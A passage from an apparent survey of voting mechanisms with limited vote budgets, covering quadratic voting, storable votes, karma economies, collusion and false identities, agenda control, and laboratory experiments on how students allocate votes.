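If each decision is equally close for everyone, the votes therefore add up people's gains after each person's gains are rescaled so that their squares have the same total for everyone. Suppose half of a group cares about only one decision and gains 1 each from winning it. The other half opposes them and has 2 each at stake on that decision and on each of three others. If everyone has 100 credits and every vote is equally likely to be pivotal, members of the first half cast 10 votes each on the disputed decision and members of the second half cast 5. The first half wins, although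 it has only half as much at stake on that decision. The rule can be relied on to maximise welfare only if everyone has about the same amount at stake overall, or if the group agrees to treat people as if they did.

How voters divide their credits also depends on how likely a vote is to change each outcome. Suppose a voter gains 10 from winning one decision and 2 from another, but a vote is ten times as likely to matter on the second. With 100 credits, the voter does best by casting about 4.5 votes on the first and 8.9 on the second. Someone reading the ballot would conclude that the voter cares more about the second decision, although the first matters five times as much to them. Similarly, a systematic minority that considers its main concern hopeless might spend its credits elsewhere, so its votes would understate how much it cares about that concern. The majority has a reason to save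 credits on decisions it regards as safe, which gives the minority a chance to win some of them unexpectedly.

### Which proofs carry over to credits

Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, define a version of quadratic voting with credits for a single election with several possible outcomes, such as candidates. Voters can cast votes for or against each outcome, as long as the squares of their votes add up to no more than B, and the outcome with the highest total wins. They prove that the majority's favourite can lose, and that adding a slightly less popular copy of an existing outcome does not change the winner if voters leave their other votes unchanged. But voters sometimes do better by giving more votes to a compromise than to their favourite.

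Their proof about the majority's favourite uses an example in which two people each cast one vote for one option and a third wins by casting three votes for the other. But if the credits expire after the election, the two have no reason to save theirs. With nine credits each and only two options, all three would spend as much as they could, and the majority would win.

Georgescu and colleagues also argue, without a full proof, that the efficiency results for money carry over to credits in large electorates. In the money version, each person spends less as the electorate grows, so eventually a small budget is enough. But people spend little money on votes because they want it for other things. If credits expire, voters will spend all of them, and the votes will reflect relative priorities instead of total gains.

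In their own model with credits, Lalley and Weyl avoid this difficulty by assuming that everyone has a large stock of credits and faces so many minor decisions that a saved credit always has the same value for future votes. A long series of small decisions might come close to meeting this assumption, but a single ballot with 100 credits and a dozen decisions does not, so the proof that quadratic prices are optimal does not directly apply to such a ballot.

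Georgescu and colleagues prove that a computer given everyone's preferences and ballots can check in a manageable number of steps whether anyone could gain by voting differently. If no one could, the ballots are an equilibrium, but the proof does not show that real voters would find one.

### Buying votes and having an equal say

How much someone will pay for votes depends on how much they care and on how much a dollar matters to them. A person buys pu/(2b) votes, where p is the chance that one more vote changes the outcome, u is their stake in it, and b is what a dollar is worth to them. If a dollar matters five times as much to a poor person as to a rich one, the rich person buys five times as many votes for the same stake.

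This distorts the outcome only if rich and poor people tend to disagree. If both groups have the same mix of views, the extra votes of the rich favour the option with higher total welfare. But suppose 80 poor people support a proposal and 20 rich people oppose it, and each rich person would lose 1. The proposal raises total welfare if each poor person gains more than 0.25. Majority rule passes it whatever they gain, while quadratic voting with money passes it only if they gain more than 1.25 each. Majority rule makes the better decision if the gain is between 0.25 and 1.25, and quadratic voting does if it is below 0.25.

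Quadratic voting with money is also little help in deciding whether to redistribute wealth. A proposal to take $1 million from one group and give it to another is worth $1 million to each side, so the votes would balance no matter which group was poorer.

Another objection is that, even if the outcomes are good, citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence major public decisions, and pricing votes in dollars gives richer citizens more opportunity. Posner and Weyl reply that money already buys influence in other ways, and that quadratic voting could reduce money's overall role by replacing some of them. Whether it would do so is hard to test in advance, and people may find it harder to accept inequality in the voting rule itself than in the politics around it.

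The price could also depend on wealth, for example by charging everyone a fixed percentage of what they own for one vote and four times that percentage for two. This would reduce the bias towards the rich, but the organisers would have to judge what a dollar is worth to different people, and some voters would resent a rule that takes their wealth into account.

*Impartiality and Democracy* describes two common objections to vote trading: that it further disadvantages the poor and that there is something wrong with selling one's vote. It distinguishes exchanging votes for money from using vote credits, as in quadratic voting and storable votes. Equal credits avoid these problems because nobody can buy more of them, and anyone who has less influence on one decision has chosen to keep more credits for other decisions.

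People have equal budgets, however, even though their stakes differ and they may cast different numbers of votes. Someone with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on one decision, or 5 on each of four, which makes 20 in total. A person whose housing and income depend on the decisions has the same budget as one for whom little will change. This is a fault if the aim is to maximise welfare, but it is what the rule should do if the aim is to give everyone an equal say. The formula for converting credits into votes cannot settle which aim is right.

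The organisers can also change people's influence by dividing a decision. If they split one decision into four, a person who cares about nothing else can cast only 5 votes on each part instead of 10 on the whole.

### Collusion and false identities

Under quadratic voting, each further vote on a decision costs more credits than the last, so a person can cast more votes with the same credits by splitting them among several identities. One person with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on a decision. If that person splits the credits equally among four identities, each identity has 25 credits and can cast 5 votes, for a total of 20. In general, splitting a budget equally among L identities multiplies the votes by √L. Splitting storable votes gains nothing, because each one counts equally.

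If each false identity receives its own 100 credits, someone with four identities can cast 40 votes on an issue instead of 10. This is proportionally no worse than under majority rule, where they could cast four votes instead of one. An AI company that gave every account a budget would face this problem, since a user could open more accounts.

Real people can also benefit by pooling their credits. Suppose four friends have 100 credits each, and each cares about a different decision. Alone, each can cast 10 votes on their own decision. If all four spend 25 credits on each of the four decisions, every decision gets 20 votes. But if the ballots are secret, each friend has a reason to cheat. A friend who spends all 100 credits on their own decision adds 10 votes to the 15 from the others, for a total of 25. If all four cheat, each decision gets only 10 votes again.

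Colluders can also save credits without changing any vote totals. In an example by Georgescu and colleagues, five people cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on the same outcome, where a minus sign means a vote against it. The votes total 3 and cost 157 credits. If the five agree to cancel opposing votes, two of them can produce the same total for 5 credits, with one casting 2 votes and the other casting 1.

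People who vote in the same direction can gain by exchanging votes. Suppose one person casts 6 votes on one outcome and 2 on another, while a second person casts 1 and 7. If the first switches to 5 and 3 and the second to 2 and 6, the totals stay at 7 and 9, but the first person uses 34 credits instead of 40 and the second uses 40 instead of 50. Georgescu and colleagues expect such opportunities in almost any real group, because people's preferences rarely match perfectly.

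The post *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* argues that colluding groups also have a stronger incentive to buy more votes, and that this advantage keeps growing as the group gets larger. Outcomes would then depend more on how well people organise. This could help a close-knit minority, but a well-organised majority could use the same methods against it.

Weyl estimates how many people would have to collude to do serious harm in the money version. A group of M people acting as one buys M times as many votes as its members would buy separately, because each member counts the benefit to the others. In an electorate the size of California's, three to seven of the most extreme voters could be enough if nobody suspects them. It would take nearly 100 when one side clearly has more to gain overall and every member must also have a reason to keep to the agreement. If the public expects collusion and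 buys more votes in response, it would take roughly a thousand.

These estimates assume that a few people stand to gain or lose very large amounts. If gains and losses have a firm upper limit, two unsuspected colluders may be enough. Weyl estimates that one person using false identities would need anywhere from one or two dozen, if nobody expects the fraud, to hundreds of thousands, if everyone does. With fixed credits, the public could not respond as strongly to expected fraud, because people would have to take the extra credits from other decisions.

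The main remedy for collusion is a secret ballot in which people cannot prove how they voted, so colluders cannot check who kept the agreement. Georgescu and colleagues point to cryptographic systems designed for this. Weyl suggests making collusion illegal and rewarding whistle-blowers. But friends or relatives who trust each other don't need proof, and people can hand over their passwords. Secrecy also doesn't stop false identities, because one person controls all of them. Stopping those requires identity checks, which may exclude people who lack documents or want to remain anonymous.

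Some online communities prefer not to identify their members. *An Efficient and Sybil Attack Resistant Voting Mechanism* (Lenzi, 2024) proposes a rule for such groups based on deposits. (A "Sybil attack" is voting under several identities.) Participants deposit money for each option, which determines their votes, and they get some or all of it back depending on the result. Each additional participant, real or false, reduces what everyone gains from taking part. Lenzi shows that people then have no reason to vote more than once, and that the option with the highest total value wins.

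The result assumes that voters are indifferent to risk, do not form coalitions and share a simple view of how votes affect the outcome. The deposits are also large. With three options, a voter's best strategy is to deposit the full amount each option is worth to them, so people without ready money could not take part on equal terms. The formula also divides the benefit of taking part by 1.5 raised to the power of the number of participants. With 100 participants, the divisor is about 4 × 10¹⁷, which leaves people with almost no reason to vote even once.

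## Theory of budgets over a long series of decisions

Most of the results so far concern a single ballot or a few meetings. Over hundreds of decisions, each person's strong and weak preferences occur in fairly predictable proportions, which makes exaggeration easier to limit. Someone who claims to care intensely about 90 decisions out of 100 is probably overstating. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) built a general theorem on this idea in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. They began by asking whether a rule like Casella's storable votes could achieve the highest possible welfare.

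### Rationing strong preferences

Their simplest case has two people voting on a proposal. Each is equally likely to be for or against it, and each has an intensity of 1 or 2 with equal probability. When they disagree, welfare is highest if a person with intensity 2 wins, but on a single decision both would claim an intensity of 2. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree gives about 86% of the maximum surplus.

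If the same two people face two such decisions, the organisers can ask each to mark one as more important, and let a marked preference beat an unmarked one. This raises the share of surplus to about 93%. If each person has to mark exactly half the decisions in a longer series, the share is about 96% for ten decisions and 99% for 100.

Marking a decision raises a person's chance of winning it by a quarter, whatever the other person does, so both do best by marking the decisions they care about most. The small remaining loss comes from chance: for example, someone who happens to feel strongly about 54 decisions out of 100 has to leave four unmarked.

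In the general version, people declare their full preference on every decision, including which side they favour. They must declare each possible preference as often as the organisers expect it to occur. The organisers then treat the declarations as true and apply a target rule, such as choosing the option with the larger total gain. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, as the number of decisions grows, everyone's average gain in every equilibrium approaches what it would be if the organisers applied the target rule to people's true preferences.

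The target rule must be efficient, meaning that no other rule would make someone better off on average without making someone else worse off. Efficiency gives people a reason to be honest. If a person could gain by swapping a strong declaration with a weak one, the others would be no worse off, since they would still face the same mix of declarations. The swap would then help one person and harm nobody, which is impossible if the rule is already efficient.

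People who are as truthful as their quotas allow also get close to their target gain whatever the others do, because the others have quotas too. The shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions, so it halves when the series is four times as long. With four equally common declarations, a person has to misstate about 7 preferences out of 100 on average, or 69 out of 10,000. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later found, in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”*, that the original paper had set its limit on these misstatements too low, but the theorem holds with a higher limit.

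### What the quotas require

To set quotas, the organisers need to know how often each person will have each preference. Suppose they expect everyone to feel strongly about half of 100 decisions, but one person feels strongly about only ten. The quota forces that person to declare 40 weak preferences as strong, so the ten that matter no longer stand out. With a vote budget, the same person could put more votes on those ten. If the quota instead covers which side people take, a person who opposes 60 proposals when the organisers expected 50 would have to declare support for ten proposals they oppose.

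The theorem also assumes that preferences are independent across decisions and across people. A systematic minority is still possible, because the expected frequencies can differ between people, and some people may always be on the opposite side from others. Suppose three people always disagree with two, and everyone's intensity is 1 or 4 with equal probability. If the target is the highest total gain, the two would win 3/16 of the decisions, or about 19%. In a large group, such a minority would almost never win, because independent intensities average out on each side. The organisers could choose a target that gives the minority more weight, but the theorem does not determine whether they should.

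To prevent collusion in groups of three or more, the rule replaces people's declarations with random ones when those declarations vary together more than independent preferences would. Members of a minority often feel strongly about the same few decisions, so the rule could replace their declarations even if they all reported honestly.

When decisions arrive over time, people use their quotas as they go, and anyone who runs out of strong declarations cannot make another. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the result still holds if the series is long enough and people are patient enough. Impatience in effect shortens the series. For someone who values each decision 5% less than the one before, an endless series carries only as much weight as 20 decisions today.

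### Artificial currencies

With an artificial currency, the organisers don't need to know how often people will care about a decision. They give everyone tokens that have no use outside the mechanism, and people bid them for what they want in each round. Only winners give up tokens, and anyone who runs out has to stop bidding.

The strongest guarantees apply to private goods, which only the winner can use. *Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) studies resources that only one group can use at a time, such as a computer cluster shared by laboratories. Suppose four laboratories with equal shares compete for 100 time slots, and each starts with 25 tokens. The highest bidder for a slot gets it and spends the tokens it bid. The paper compares what a laboratory gains this way with what it would gain by taking its fair share, which here means its 25 best slots.

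A laboratory can secure about half of that gain by bidding two tokens whenever one of its best slots comes up. It has enough tokens for 12 such bids. The other three laboratories have 75 tokens between them, so they can outbid it in at most 37 rounds, and they do not know which rounds it cares about. A fixed bid cannot guarantee more than half, because opponents know exactly how much to bid to beat it. Lin and colleagues show that bidding a random amount between 0 and about 2.41 tokens raises the guarantee to about 59% in a long series. No mechanism can guarantee everyone more than about 63%.

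Karma economies also return the winners' payments to the group. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drivers who bid tokens each day for space in a highway's priority lanes. The highest bidders get in and pay, and at the end of the day everyone receives an equal share of the payments. A driver who is not in a hurry can stay in the slow lanes and build up tokens for a day when being late would matter more.

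Elokda and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the equilibrium of a karma economy maximises long-run Nash welfare, the product of everyone's average gains. Doubling the scale on which one person measures their gains doubles this product for every possible outcome, so the best outcome stays the same. Maximising Nash welfare therefore does not require comparing gains between people, as maximising the sum would. It also gives more weight to someone who has gained little so far, because the same small improvement raises the product by a larger proportion when it goes to that person.

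### Why shared outcomes are harder

When a laboratory loses a time slot, its rivals have had to spend some of their budget to get it. A shared outcome may benefit many people at once, and each of them would rather let the others spend their budgets on it. The outcome of a vote also applies to people who opposed it.

*Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first of these difficulties. In its basic model, the organisers can provide a shared good, such as a night's telescope data, in only a limited number of rounds. They issue one credit for each time they can provide it, and divide the credits among people in proportion to their share of influence. In each round, people report how much they want the good. A payment rule then determines whether it is provided, who gets access and how the one-credit charge is divided.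 Anyone whose balance falls below the highest possible charge can no longer take part.

The theorem is about people who divide their true value by a fixed number, chosen so that their credits last until the end of the series. Onyeze and colleagues compare the result with the core, a standard from cooperative game theory. An outcome is in the core if no group could use its own share of the rounds to make all its members better off. They prove that a long series has an approximate equilibrium in which, with high probability, no group could give every member more than 1 + γ times their current gain, apart from a difference that becomes negligible.

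The constant γ depends on the payment rule. It is 0 if people can only scale their values, as simple automated bidders might, and pay in proportion to their reports. But people who can report anything may understate their values when they expect others to pay. For payment rules that remove this incentive, γ is Hₙ − 1, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n and n is the number of people. A group might then be able to give its members up to 2.28 times as much with five people, and up to 5.19 times as much with 100.

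A version of their example shows how people can lose this much. Three researchers with 100 credits each share a telescope that can open on 300 of 600 nights, at one credit per night. On half the nights, the data are worth 1 to one researcher and nothing to the others, and each researcher has 100 such nights. On the other half, the shared nights, the data are worth just under 1, just under 1/2 and just under 1/3 to the three researchers, in random order. Under the payment rule, the largest group whose members are all willing to split the cost equally pays for the night. No such group exists on the shared nights, because one researcher will not quite pay 1/3, only one will pay 1/2, and nobody will pay the full credit. The researchers therefore spend everything on their individual nights and gain 100 each. They would have gained about 183 each if the telescope had opened on the shared nights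 instead.

This theorem has two advantages over quotas, since the organisers do not need to know anyone's preferences in advance and people can care about the same rounds. But it assumes that the organisers can deny access to people who do not contribute credits and that the good never harms anyone. A yes-or-no decision that binds everyone meets neither condition. The result also describes one equilibrium, not a minimum that people can secure for themselves. If others bid too aggressively and run out of credits early, a person may do best by bidding the same way, since nobody else will have credits to contribute later.

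### Paying only when you win

Under ordinary storable votes, people lose the votes they cast whether or not they win. *Storable Votes with a Pay-as-You-Win Mechanism* (Macias, 2023) proposes that only the winning side lose the votes it cast, and that those votes then be shared equally among everyone. This is close to a karma economy in which people bid for decisions instead of lane space.

Suppose three people always disagree with two, and everyone starts with ten votes. The members of the majority cast five votes each in every round. The members of the minority cast six each in the first two rounds and ten each in the third.

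| Round | Majority's votes | Minority's votes | Winner | Each person receives | New balance, majority member | New balance, minority member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 12 | Majority | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| 2 | 15 | 12 | Majority | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 15 | 20 | Minority | 4 | 10 | 10 |

By the third round, the majority had only 18 votes left, so it could no longer have blocked the minority. Under ordinary storable votes without new allotments, each minority member would have had four votes left after the first round and could not have cast six in the second.

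Because the losing side spends none of its budget, people need not hide their interest in a decision that they will probably lose. But votes for a lost cause no longer show how much people care. A group that is sure it will lose can cast far more votes than its feelings justify, perhaps to frighten its opponents into spending more next time. It risks having to spend its budget on those votes if it unexpectedly wins.

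Two measures show how well the rule works. The enfranchisement gap compares a group's share of political influence with how often it wins. In the example, the minority makes up 40% of the group and wins 33% of the decisions, so the gap is fairly small. The efficiency ratio is the share of surplus, from 0 to 1. The two measures can conflict because a minority victory lowers welfare when the decision matters equally to everyone.

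In the simulations for the 2023 version, the ratio was between 0.7 and 1 when the minority made up more than 10% of the group. For smaller minorities, Macias found it unstable and often low. In simulations published in 2024, pay-as-you-win did better than ordinary storable votes on enfranchisement in every case and usually on efficiency, with a ratio of around 0.7. These simulations treat each group as a single player that plans ahead perfectly, so they leave out the coordination problems that separate voters would have. The proofs about karma economies do not fill this gap, because they concern resources that only the winners use.

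### Budgets without an end date

A budget for a fixed number of decisions is easy to plan. With 100 votes for 100 decisions, a person who has used 70 by the halfway point knows they are using them too fast. But, as in the two-meeting model, leftover votes distort the last decisions. Many organisations also do not know how many decisions they will face, so they need a way to replenish the budget.

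Under Casella's original rule, which gives each person one new vote per meeting, nobody runs out permanently, but saved votes can accumulate without limit. Suppose 100 people receive one vote per decision, and 90 of them use it immediately. The other ten save theirs until they have 50 each. They could then outvote the other 90 six times in a row, possibly on closely related decisions and before the majority could build up its own savings.

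A cap on savings would prevent such a run, but a low cap can shut out a minority completely. If the majority casts one vote each, a minority that makes up a share m of the group can win only if its members can hold more than

(1 − m)/m

votes each. A minority of 10% needs more than nine votes per person, and a minority of 5% needs more than 19. With a cap of ten, the ten savers could still win about one decision in ten, which is nearly as often as they could without a cap. With a cap of five, they could never win. Making votes expire has much the same effect, since a person who receives one vote per decision can never hold more than ten if each lasts for ten decisions.

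Pay-as-you-win needs no new votes because it recirculates the existing ones. The total stays the same, so one group can save more only if others hold less. A group can still hoard votes, but it can't win without using them.

Borrowing from later meetings, which Casella rules out, would help someone whose most important decision comes first. Handing out the whole budget at the start has the same effect as letting people borrow every future allotment. Both let a person use their whole budget on an early decision and then leave, while the others have to live with the later decisions. Limiting debt to a few allotments would reduce this problem, as would lending only to people who are likely to stay.

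Newcomers create a similar difficulty. If people receive their whole budget at the start of a 100-decision series, someone who joins after 60 decisions could fairly receive 40% of it. Under regular replenishment, newcomers get the same allotment as long-standing members but have no savings, so they may be weaker at first. Under pay-as-you-win, they soon receive part of the votes that winners spend. If a sixth person joined the example group with no votes, and the majority again spent 15, the newcomer would receive 2.5 votes.

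Giving newcomers a full balance would put them on equal terms immediately, but it would also reward people who spend everything, leave and rejoin under another name. Even without a starting balance, pay-as-you-win gives people a reason to open false accounts, because each account receives an equal share of every payment.

The organisers also have to choose which decisions draw on the same budget. Elokda and colleagues discuss a city that could use one karma currency for both electricity and transport, or a separate one for each. A common budget lets people give up influence in one area to gain it in another. Separate budgets stop a group that saves on minor matters from using all its savings to dominate one important area, but they also stop a minority from concentrating its votes in the only area it cares about.

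### Who sets the agenda

Under a vote budget, the order of decisions could matter even if the list of decisions is fixed. A committee chair could put controversial proposals first so that the other members use up their extra votes before the chair's favourite comes up. Casella (2011), in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, examined this possibility in theory and in a laboratory experiment. The study first appeared in 2008 as *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control. Theory and Experiments*.

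In the model, a committee votes on a known list of unrelated proposals, and each member has a single bonus vote. The chair chooses the order of the proposals after learning their own preferences, but cannot add, remove or reword proposals.

The other members can anticipate what the chair is doing, so the order works mainly as a signal. In one equilibrium, the chair puts their favourite in a random position, so the order reveals nothing and everyone uses the bonus vote on the proposal they care about most, as they would without a chair. In other equilibria, the chair always puts their favourite in a particular place, such as first. The other members then know where the chair will use the bonus vote, and they tend to use theirs elsewhere to avoid competing with the chair's.

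For example, with three members, two proposals and uniformly distributed intensities, the chair might always put their favourite first. Each of the other members then uses their bonus vote on the first proposal only if they care about it at least 1.5 times as much as the second. This happens a third of the time, compared with half the time if the order reveals nothing. The chair gains because fewer bonus votes compete with their own.

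The effect is small. For three proposals, Casella calculates these shares of surplus:

| Committee size | Majority rule | Bonus vote, order reveals nothing | Bonus vote, order reveals the chair's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members | 92.3% | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| 4 members | 80.4% | 90.8% | 90.9% |

When the order reveals the favourite, the chair expects to gain about 2% more than each of the other members in a committee of three, and about 1% more in a committee of four. Casella found similarly small effects on welfare in every numerical example, but could not prove that they are always small.

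In the experiment, 112 students at New York University voted in groups of three or four on series of three proposals. Each proposal was worth up to 100 points to each student, who could be for or against it. In some rounds the computer chose the order of the proposals at random, and in others a member of the group chose it.

When the computer chose the order, the students failed to use the bonus vote on their most important proposal in only 8% of cases, and they showed little sign of holding on to it for too long. When a student chair chose the order, the rate rose to 10%. Their choices were a worse fit for the equilibria in which the order carries information, with error rates of 13% to 15%. Practice seemed to help. In the last five rounds, students who had started with the computer's order made errors 6% of the time, compared with 17% for those who had only voted under a chair.

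These mistakes hardly affected the results. The students' earnings were very close to the theoretical predictions, and chairs did no better than other members. The obvious strategy of using the bonus vote on one's top priority is nearly the best one, even when somebody else controls the order.

### Decoy proposals

The experiment does not test what happens when someone can add proposals to the list. A group could put forward something its opponents dread so that they use up their votes to stop it, and then introduce the proposal it actually wants.

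Pay-as-you-win makes this easier. Suppose two opposing groups each have five people with ten votes apiece, so each group has 50. The first group proposes a decoy and casts 40 votes for it, and the second casts 41 to defeat it. Under ordinary storable votes, both groups lose the votes they cast, which leaves them with 10 and 9. Under pay-as-you-win, the first group gets its 40 votes back, while the second loses its 41, which are split equally between the two groups. The first group now has 70.5 votes and the second has 29.5, so the first can easily win the vote on its real proposal.

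The tactic can backfire. If the second group guesses that the decoy is a bluff and does not respond, the first group spends 40 votes on something it may not want. But the second group may not dare to ignore the decoy if it would seriously harm them.

A partial remedy is to deduct from the winning side's budget only as many votes as the losing side cast. The defenders could then commit 41 votes to be safe and spend only five if the decoy attracted five. This protects them against decoys with little support, but not against the one in the example, where they would still spend 40.

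Other remedies concern the agenda. The organisers could require a minimum number of supporters for each proposal, or make its sponsors give up some votes even if it fails. The second rule would use up the votes of sponsors who repeatedly propose decoys, but it would also burden a small minority with a serious proposal and few votes to spare. Publishing the whole list before voting starts, as in Casella's experiment, would let people save votes for the decisions they care about most, but it would not protect a group that faces more serious threats than it has the votes to defeat.

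## Laboratory experiments

To choose the best number of votes to cast on a proposal, voters have to compare their chance of being decisive now with their chance of being decisive later, and both depend on how everyone else votes. If ordinary people cannot make this comparison, the gains that theory predicts might disappear.

Experimenters assign a money value to each outcome, so they can measure any loss to the group exactly by adding up its earnings and comparing the total with what the same preferences would have yielded under majority rule, in equilibrium, or with the best possible decisions. Surveys cannot provide such totals because they do not show exactly how much each respondent has at stake.

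### Groups of two, three and six

*An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested the rule on 182 students at Caltech and UCLA. The students voted in groups of two, three or six on a series of two or three proposals. Each had one regular vote per proposal, plus as many bonus votes as there were proposals. Before each vote, the computer gave every student a preference between −100 and 100, with all whole numbers except zero equally likely. Students did not know other people's preferences or their own later ones. After each series they joined new groups and started again, usually for 30 rounds.

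The table shows the share of surplus that theory predicts. In this experiment, 0% means that a coin toss settles every disagreement, while unanimous groups still get what they want. Majority rule therefore scores 0% in groups of two, where every disagreement is a tie.

| Group size | Majority rule | Storable votes, two proposals | Storable votes, three proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 37% | 53% |
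| 3 | 86% | 80–86%, depending on the equilibrium | 81% |
| 6 | 81% | 87% | 86% |

The students earned almost exactly what theory predicted. Compared with majority rule, storable votes raised the share of surplus by an average of 38 percentage points in groups of two and 4 points in groups of six. They lowered it by 3 points in groups of three, which fits the theory for committees of that size.

The students got these results without following the equilibrium strategy. With two people and two proposals, the best strategy, whatever the other person does, is to cast all three available votes on the first proposal if its intensity is above 50, and one vote otherwise. Casting two votes is never best, yet the most common pattern was to cast one vote at low intensities, two in the middle and three at high ones. The median student switched to two votes at an intensity of about 37, and to three between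 58 and 68. These thresholds were similar in larger groups, where the equilibrium is different, and changed little with practice.

Nearly all the students cast more votes when they cared more. In every session with two proposals, more than half of the students broke this pattern in fewer than 10% of their choices. When Casella and colleagues simulated 21 people who chose their votes at random, only two broke it in fewer than 40% of their choices.

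### Why the mistakes cost so little

Suppose a student in a group of two has an intensity of 60 and casts two votes instead of three. The student gives up some chance of winning a proposal worth 60 in return for an equal chance of winning a later one worth 50 on average. The expected loss from this mistake is small. It would be four and a half times as large if the student held back a vote at an intensity of 95. The students made errors less often when the expected loss was larger. A model with this feature fit their choices much better than one in which people follow the equilibrium apart from occasional random slips.

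Some of the mistakes also helped the other person. If both members of a pair cast one, two or three votes, with thresholds at 33 and 66, their votes better reflect how much each cares than if they cast only one or three, and the pair would get 44% of the surplus instead of 37%. This is not an equilibrium, because either member could earn more by switching to the all-or-nothing strategy, but many students came close to this strategy of casting one, two or three votes. Of the 36 students in these groups, 25 used thresholds that would earn them more against a typical opponent than people earn in equilibrium.

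Mistakes are more serious if people ignore intensity altogether. When Casella and colleagues recalculated the students' earnings as if each student had cast a random number of votes, earnings fell in every treatment.

### Minorities that always face a larger group

*Minorities and Storable Votes* reports experiments with 167 students at Caltech, UCLA and Princeton, who voted in groups split into a majority and a minority with permanently opposed interests. Groups had three students against two in ten of the eleven sessions, and five against four in the other. Each student voted on two proposals and had two bonus votes. Students stayed on the same side for the whole session, but the computer kept regrouping them. Under majority rule, the minority would have earned nothing.

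In three sessions, the computer gave each student a separate intensity. In the other eight, all members of a group cared equally about a proposal. Casella and colleagues compared the results with the equilibrium predictions:

| Groups and intensities | Minority victories, predicted | Minority victories, actual | Minority member's earnings relative to majority member's, predicted | Relative earnings, actual |
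|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 2, separate | 19% | about 15% | 26% | 16–20% |
| 5 against 4, separate | 25% | about 23% | 36% | 30% |
| 3 against 2, shared | 25% | 20–25% | 39% | 33–45% |

The minority clearly gained from storable votes, but total welfare fell short of theoretical predictions. When intensities were separate, the share of surplus was almost 10 percentage points lower than under majority rule, compared with a predicted loss of 4 points. When intensities were shared, it was 2 points higher, compared with a predicted gain of 7. Casella and colleagues regard these results as evidence that the rule is robust, but the shortfall of about 5 points in both cases eliminated most of the gain predicted for shared intensities.

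The sessions with shared intensities took three forms. In some, group members voted separately without communicating. In others, they could first exchange anonymous messages. In the rest, a single student cast all the group's votes. This last arrangement produced two of the three largest losses compared with majority rule, even though it removes any problem of coordination. In one session at UCLA, nearly half of the choices made by a quarter of the students broke the pattern of casting more votes at higher intensities. Casella and colleagues suspect that the students had too many options. A student voting for a whole majority could cast anything from three to nine votes on the first proposal, while a student voting individually could cast only one, two or three.

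Students who voted separately also had trouble coordinating, and their group's total votes often failed to rise with the intensity of its preference. These failures were usually small, because each student still tended to cast more votes at higher intensities. Messages between students helped, especially for the minority, and in the sessions that allowed messages, these failures occurred in fewer than 10% of each minority group's choices.

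Mistakes reduce the minority's earnings more than the majority's. With separate intensities and three people against two, a minority member who always puts one bonus vote on each proposal earns almost 15% less than in equilibrium, compared with almost 4% less for a majority member who does the same. With shared intensities, the difference can be much larger. If the two minority members together always cast four votes on each proposal, they lose both to a majority that casts five on one and seven on the other. A majority that splits its votes evenly earns only about 8% less. The students in the minority came closer to the equilibrium thresholds than those in the majority, perhaps because they had more to lose. In nine of the eleven sessions, however, they still earned less relative to the majority than theory predicted.

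A minority can also do well without knowing the equilibrium of the guessing game described earlier, where each side tries to predict where the other will put its votes. In the experiment for *Democracy for Polarized Committees*, Casella and colleagues found that the minority won as often as theory predicted, even though participants did not follow the equilibrium. Participants understood that the minority had to concentrate its votes in places the majority could not predict, and their exact choices mattered much less.

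### Dividing votes among issues known in advance

In *A Simple Mechanism for Resolving Conflict*, Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2009) tested how people vote when they can see the whole list of decisions in advance. The 162 participants, students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, voted in pairs and were always on opposite sides. Each had six votes to divide among two, three or six issues, and the values of the issues always added up to 600 euro cents. They played 50 rounds with changing partners.

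With two issues, the best strategy is to put all six votes on the more valuable one. A student whose issues are worth 400 and 200 should cast all six votes on the first instead of splitting them four and two. The proportion of students who did this rose from 47% to 83% over the first 15 rounds. The equilibrium is harder to find with more issues, and the proportion of students who followed it never exceeded 48% in any round with three issues, or 67% with six. But students cast fewer votes on a more valuable issue than on a less valuable one in only 4% of all cases.

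The table shows shares of surplus, where 0% is the result of deciding every issue by coin toss. For the "random but ordered" column, Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer simulated people who divided their votes at random but never put fewer votes on an issue they valued more. In the last column, people honestly rank the issues and each issue goes to whoever ranks it higher.

| Number of issues | Students | Equilibrium | Random but ordered | Honest ranking |
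|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 71% | 74% |
| 3 | 87% | 97% | 74% | 84% |
| 6 | 90% | 98% | 75% | 93% |

Most of the gain therefore comes from giving more votes to more important issues, even if the amounts are poorly chosen. With six issues, a ranking would have done slightly better than the students did with their votes. This supports giving people bonus votes of fixed sizes to assign in order of importance. A ranking would do less well if many people cared about one issue far more than the rest, because it doesn't show how much more they care.

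Despite the high totals, in 33% of cases with six issues, a different set of decisions could have made one student better off without hurting the other, compared with 6% in equilibrium. For example, one student might have won an issue worth 50 and lost one worth 100, while the opponent would have been happy to swap them.

As students gained experience, they also concentrated their votes more heavily than their preferences alone would suggest. Someone who casts six votes on one issue and none on another may value the two issues at 350 and 250. Such votes can lead to good decisions, but reading them as survey answers can give a misleading picture of what people care about.

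Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer also describe an experiment by Engelmann and Grimm on Jackson and Sonnenschein's method, which limits how often people can declare a strong preference. The method achieved nearly all the possible gains.

### Buying votes at a quadratic price

Quadratic voting requires people to judge how likely their votes are to decide the outcome, as well as their own preferences. In *One Man, One Bid*, Goeree and Zhang (2016) compared it with majority rule in groups of three and eleven, with 250 participants in Zürich. They tested the version with money, so each round had a single decision and participants bought votes out of their earnings. Each participant then received a rebate equal to the average of what the others had paid.

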